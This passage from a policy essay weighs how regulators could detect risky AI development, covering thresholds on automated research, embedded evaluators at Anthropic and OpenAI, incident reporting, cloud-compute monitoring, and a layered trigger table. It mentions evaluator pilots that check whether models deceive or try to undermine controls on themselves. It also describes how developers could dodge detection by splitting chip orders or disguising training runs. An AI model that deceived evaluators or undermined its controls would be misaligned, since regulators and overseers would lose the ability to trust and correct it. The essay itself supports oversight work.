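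The think tank IFP proposes a less rigid system. Officials would decide which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move compute and staff to other work, such as deploying AI more widely or making automated research safer.

Any such rule needs information that only companies have. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds that evidence on automated research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases. A law could require regular releases, but it would do little about a group that copies published methods, because such a group does hardly any research that could be measured.

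### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone also has to check what companies report. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal tools and systems. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that they can see nearly as much as the company's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

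Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information, including details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators with access to this information could check the compute totals that regulators now have to take on trust. Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent and to hold no shares in the companies they assess. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

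METR's earlier study of Anthropic's research illustrates what the public can learn this way. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether a finding depended on it. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check the reasoning. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is a much weaker reason to keep the evidence from a regulator than from the public, so a law could let evaluators send officials a confidential version.

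OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as OpenAI's first assessors. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at training and internal use as well as tests, and Apollo Research may explain publicly what it was not allowed to see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

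OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this.

Embedded evaluators can give officials very early warning, since they may hear of a model while the company is still planning it. They can also compare a model's behavior in tests and in real work. But a company that chooses the scope of their work can steer them away from an awkward project, and a four-month visit won't cover a model trained after it ends. A legal trigger based on their reports would need permanent access, a duty to inform the authorities, and enough skilled evaluators for every covered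 company.

### Incidents

An incident report usually comes later than the other signals, because something has already gone wrong, but it is still valuable because it describes what a model did in the real world. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues expect serious incidents to become more frequent as models improve, and officials will need a way to sort the urgent reports from the rest.

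Current state laws limit what officials can learn, because developers don't have to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold or, in California, events like the Hugging Face break-in. The developer also decides, at least at first, whether an event qualifies, and a company that monitors its agents poorly may not notice one. If developers had to report incidents regardless of a model's training compute, a report could alert officials to an efficient model that the compute threshold had missed.

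Most of the signals in this section come from a company that officials already know. Officials can't send an evaluator to a company they have never heard of or ask for its research figures. Incidents are an exception because victims and cloud companies can report them too. A hacked company can report the attack without knowing who trained the model, although the attack may leave no evidence of who did.

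Hardware can also lead officials to an unknown developer before any harm occurs, because somebody has to sell or rent the chips and supply the power. The search is wide, since Epoch AI estimates that more than half of the world's AI compute is probably in use outside the five leading developers. But officials can start from a list of sites and customers, which a capability test can't provide.

### A layered trigger

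No single signal is both early and hard to avoid, but a law could combine several of the proposals. The table applies one such combination to two hypothetical cases. In the first, a leading company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and uses it only internally. In the second, a group unknown to officials trains an efficient model with 2 × 10^25 operations on rented chips and tells nobody.

| Layer | Leading company's unreleased model | Unknown group's model |
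|---|---|---|
| Developers report any planned training run above 10^25 operations | The company reports it | The group breaks the law and stays silent |
| Cloud companies identify customers who rent enough chips for such a run | Adds little, since officials know the company | Officials see a large customer with no matching report |
| An evaluator measures loss after pretraining | Shows how efficient the training was | Impossible until officials find the group |
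| Evaluators test capabilities before internal use and again before release | A high score leads to tests for specific dangers | Impossible until officials find the group |
| Embedded evaluators at large companies report on research speed and the division of compute | Shows whether the model is speeding up research | Does not apply |
| Anyone can report an incident, and officials can designate a model of any size | A backup if the company hides something | Possibly the first sign of the model |

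California's present law would require no report on the company's model. Under the layered rules, officials would know about it before training began. If its index score then came out several points above that of the company's best released model, as happened with the unreleased Claude model from November that 机器之心 described, officials could require tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons before thousands of the company's agents started using it.

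Capability tests and reports from inside developers can be the trigger only if the company is honest or evaluators can detect when it isn't. A company could describe a large training run as a series of experiments. An evaluator with access to its computing records could compare the reported operations with the chips in use, and employees who can safely speak to the authorities would be a further check.

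The unknown group needs about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. A customer that size would stand out at many cloud companies. Officials could ask what the chips were for, but the answer might well be innocent, since a business that runs models for its customers could rent as many. The cloud company's records of traffic between the chips would help distinguish training from other work.

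If the group split its order evenly among three cloud companies, each would see fewer than 1,000 chips. Officials would notice only if the companies shared their records, and officials might have no power over a provider abroad. If the compute needed for the same capability falls sixfold a year, a similar group could train an equally capable model a year later with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or some 490 H100s for 100 days. For officials to catch that group, cloud companies would have to report far smaller customers, including many ordinary businesses.

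If the group published its model, researchers could measure its capabilities within days and officials could designate it, but by then anyone could have downloaded a copy. If it kept the model private, officials might first hear of it from the victim of an attack.
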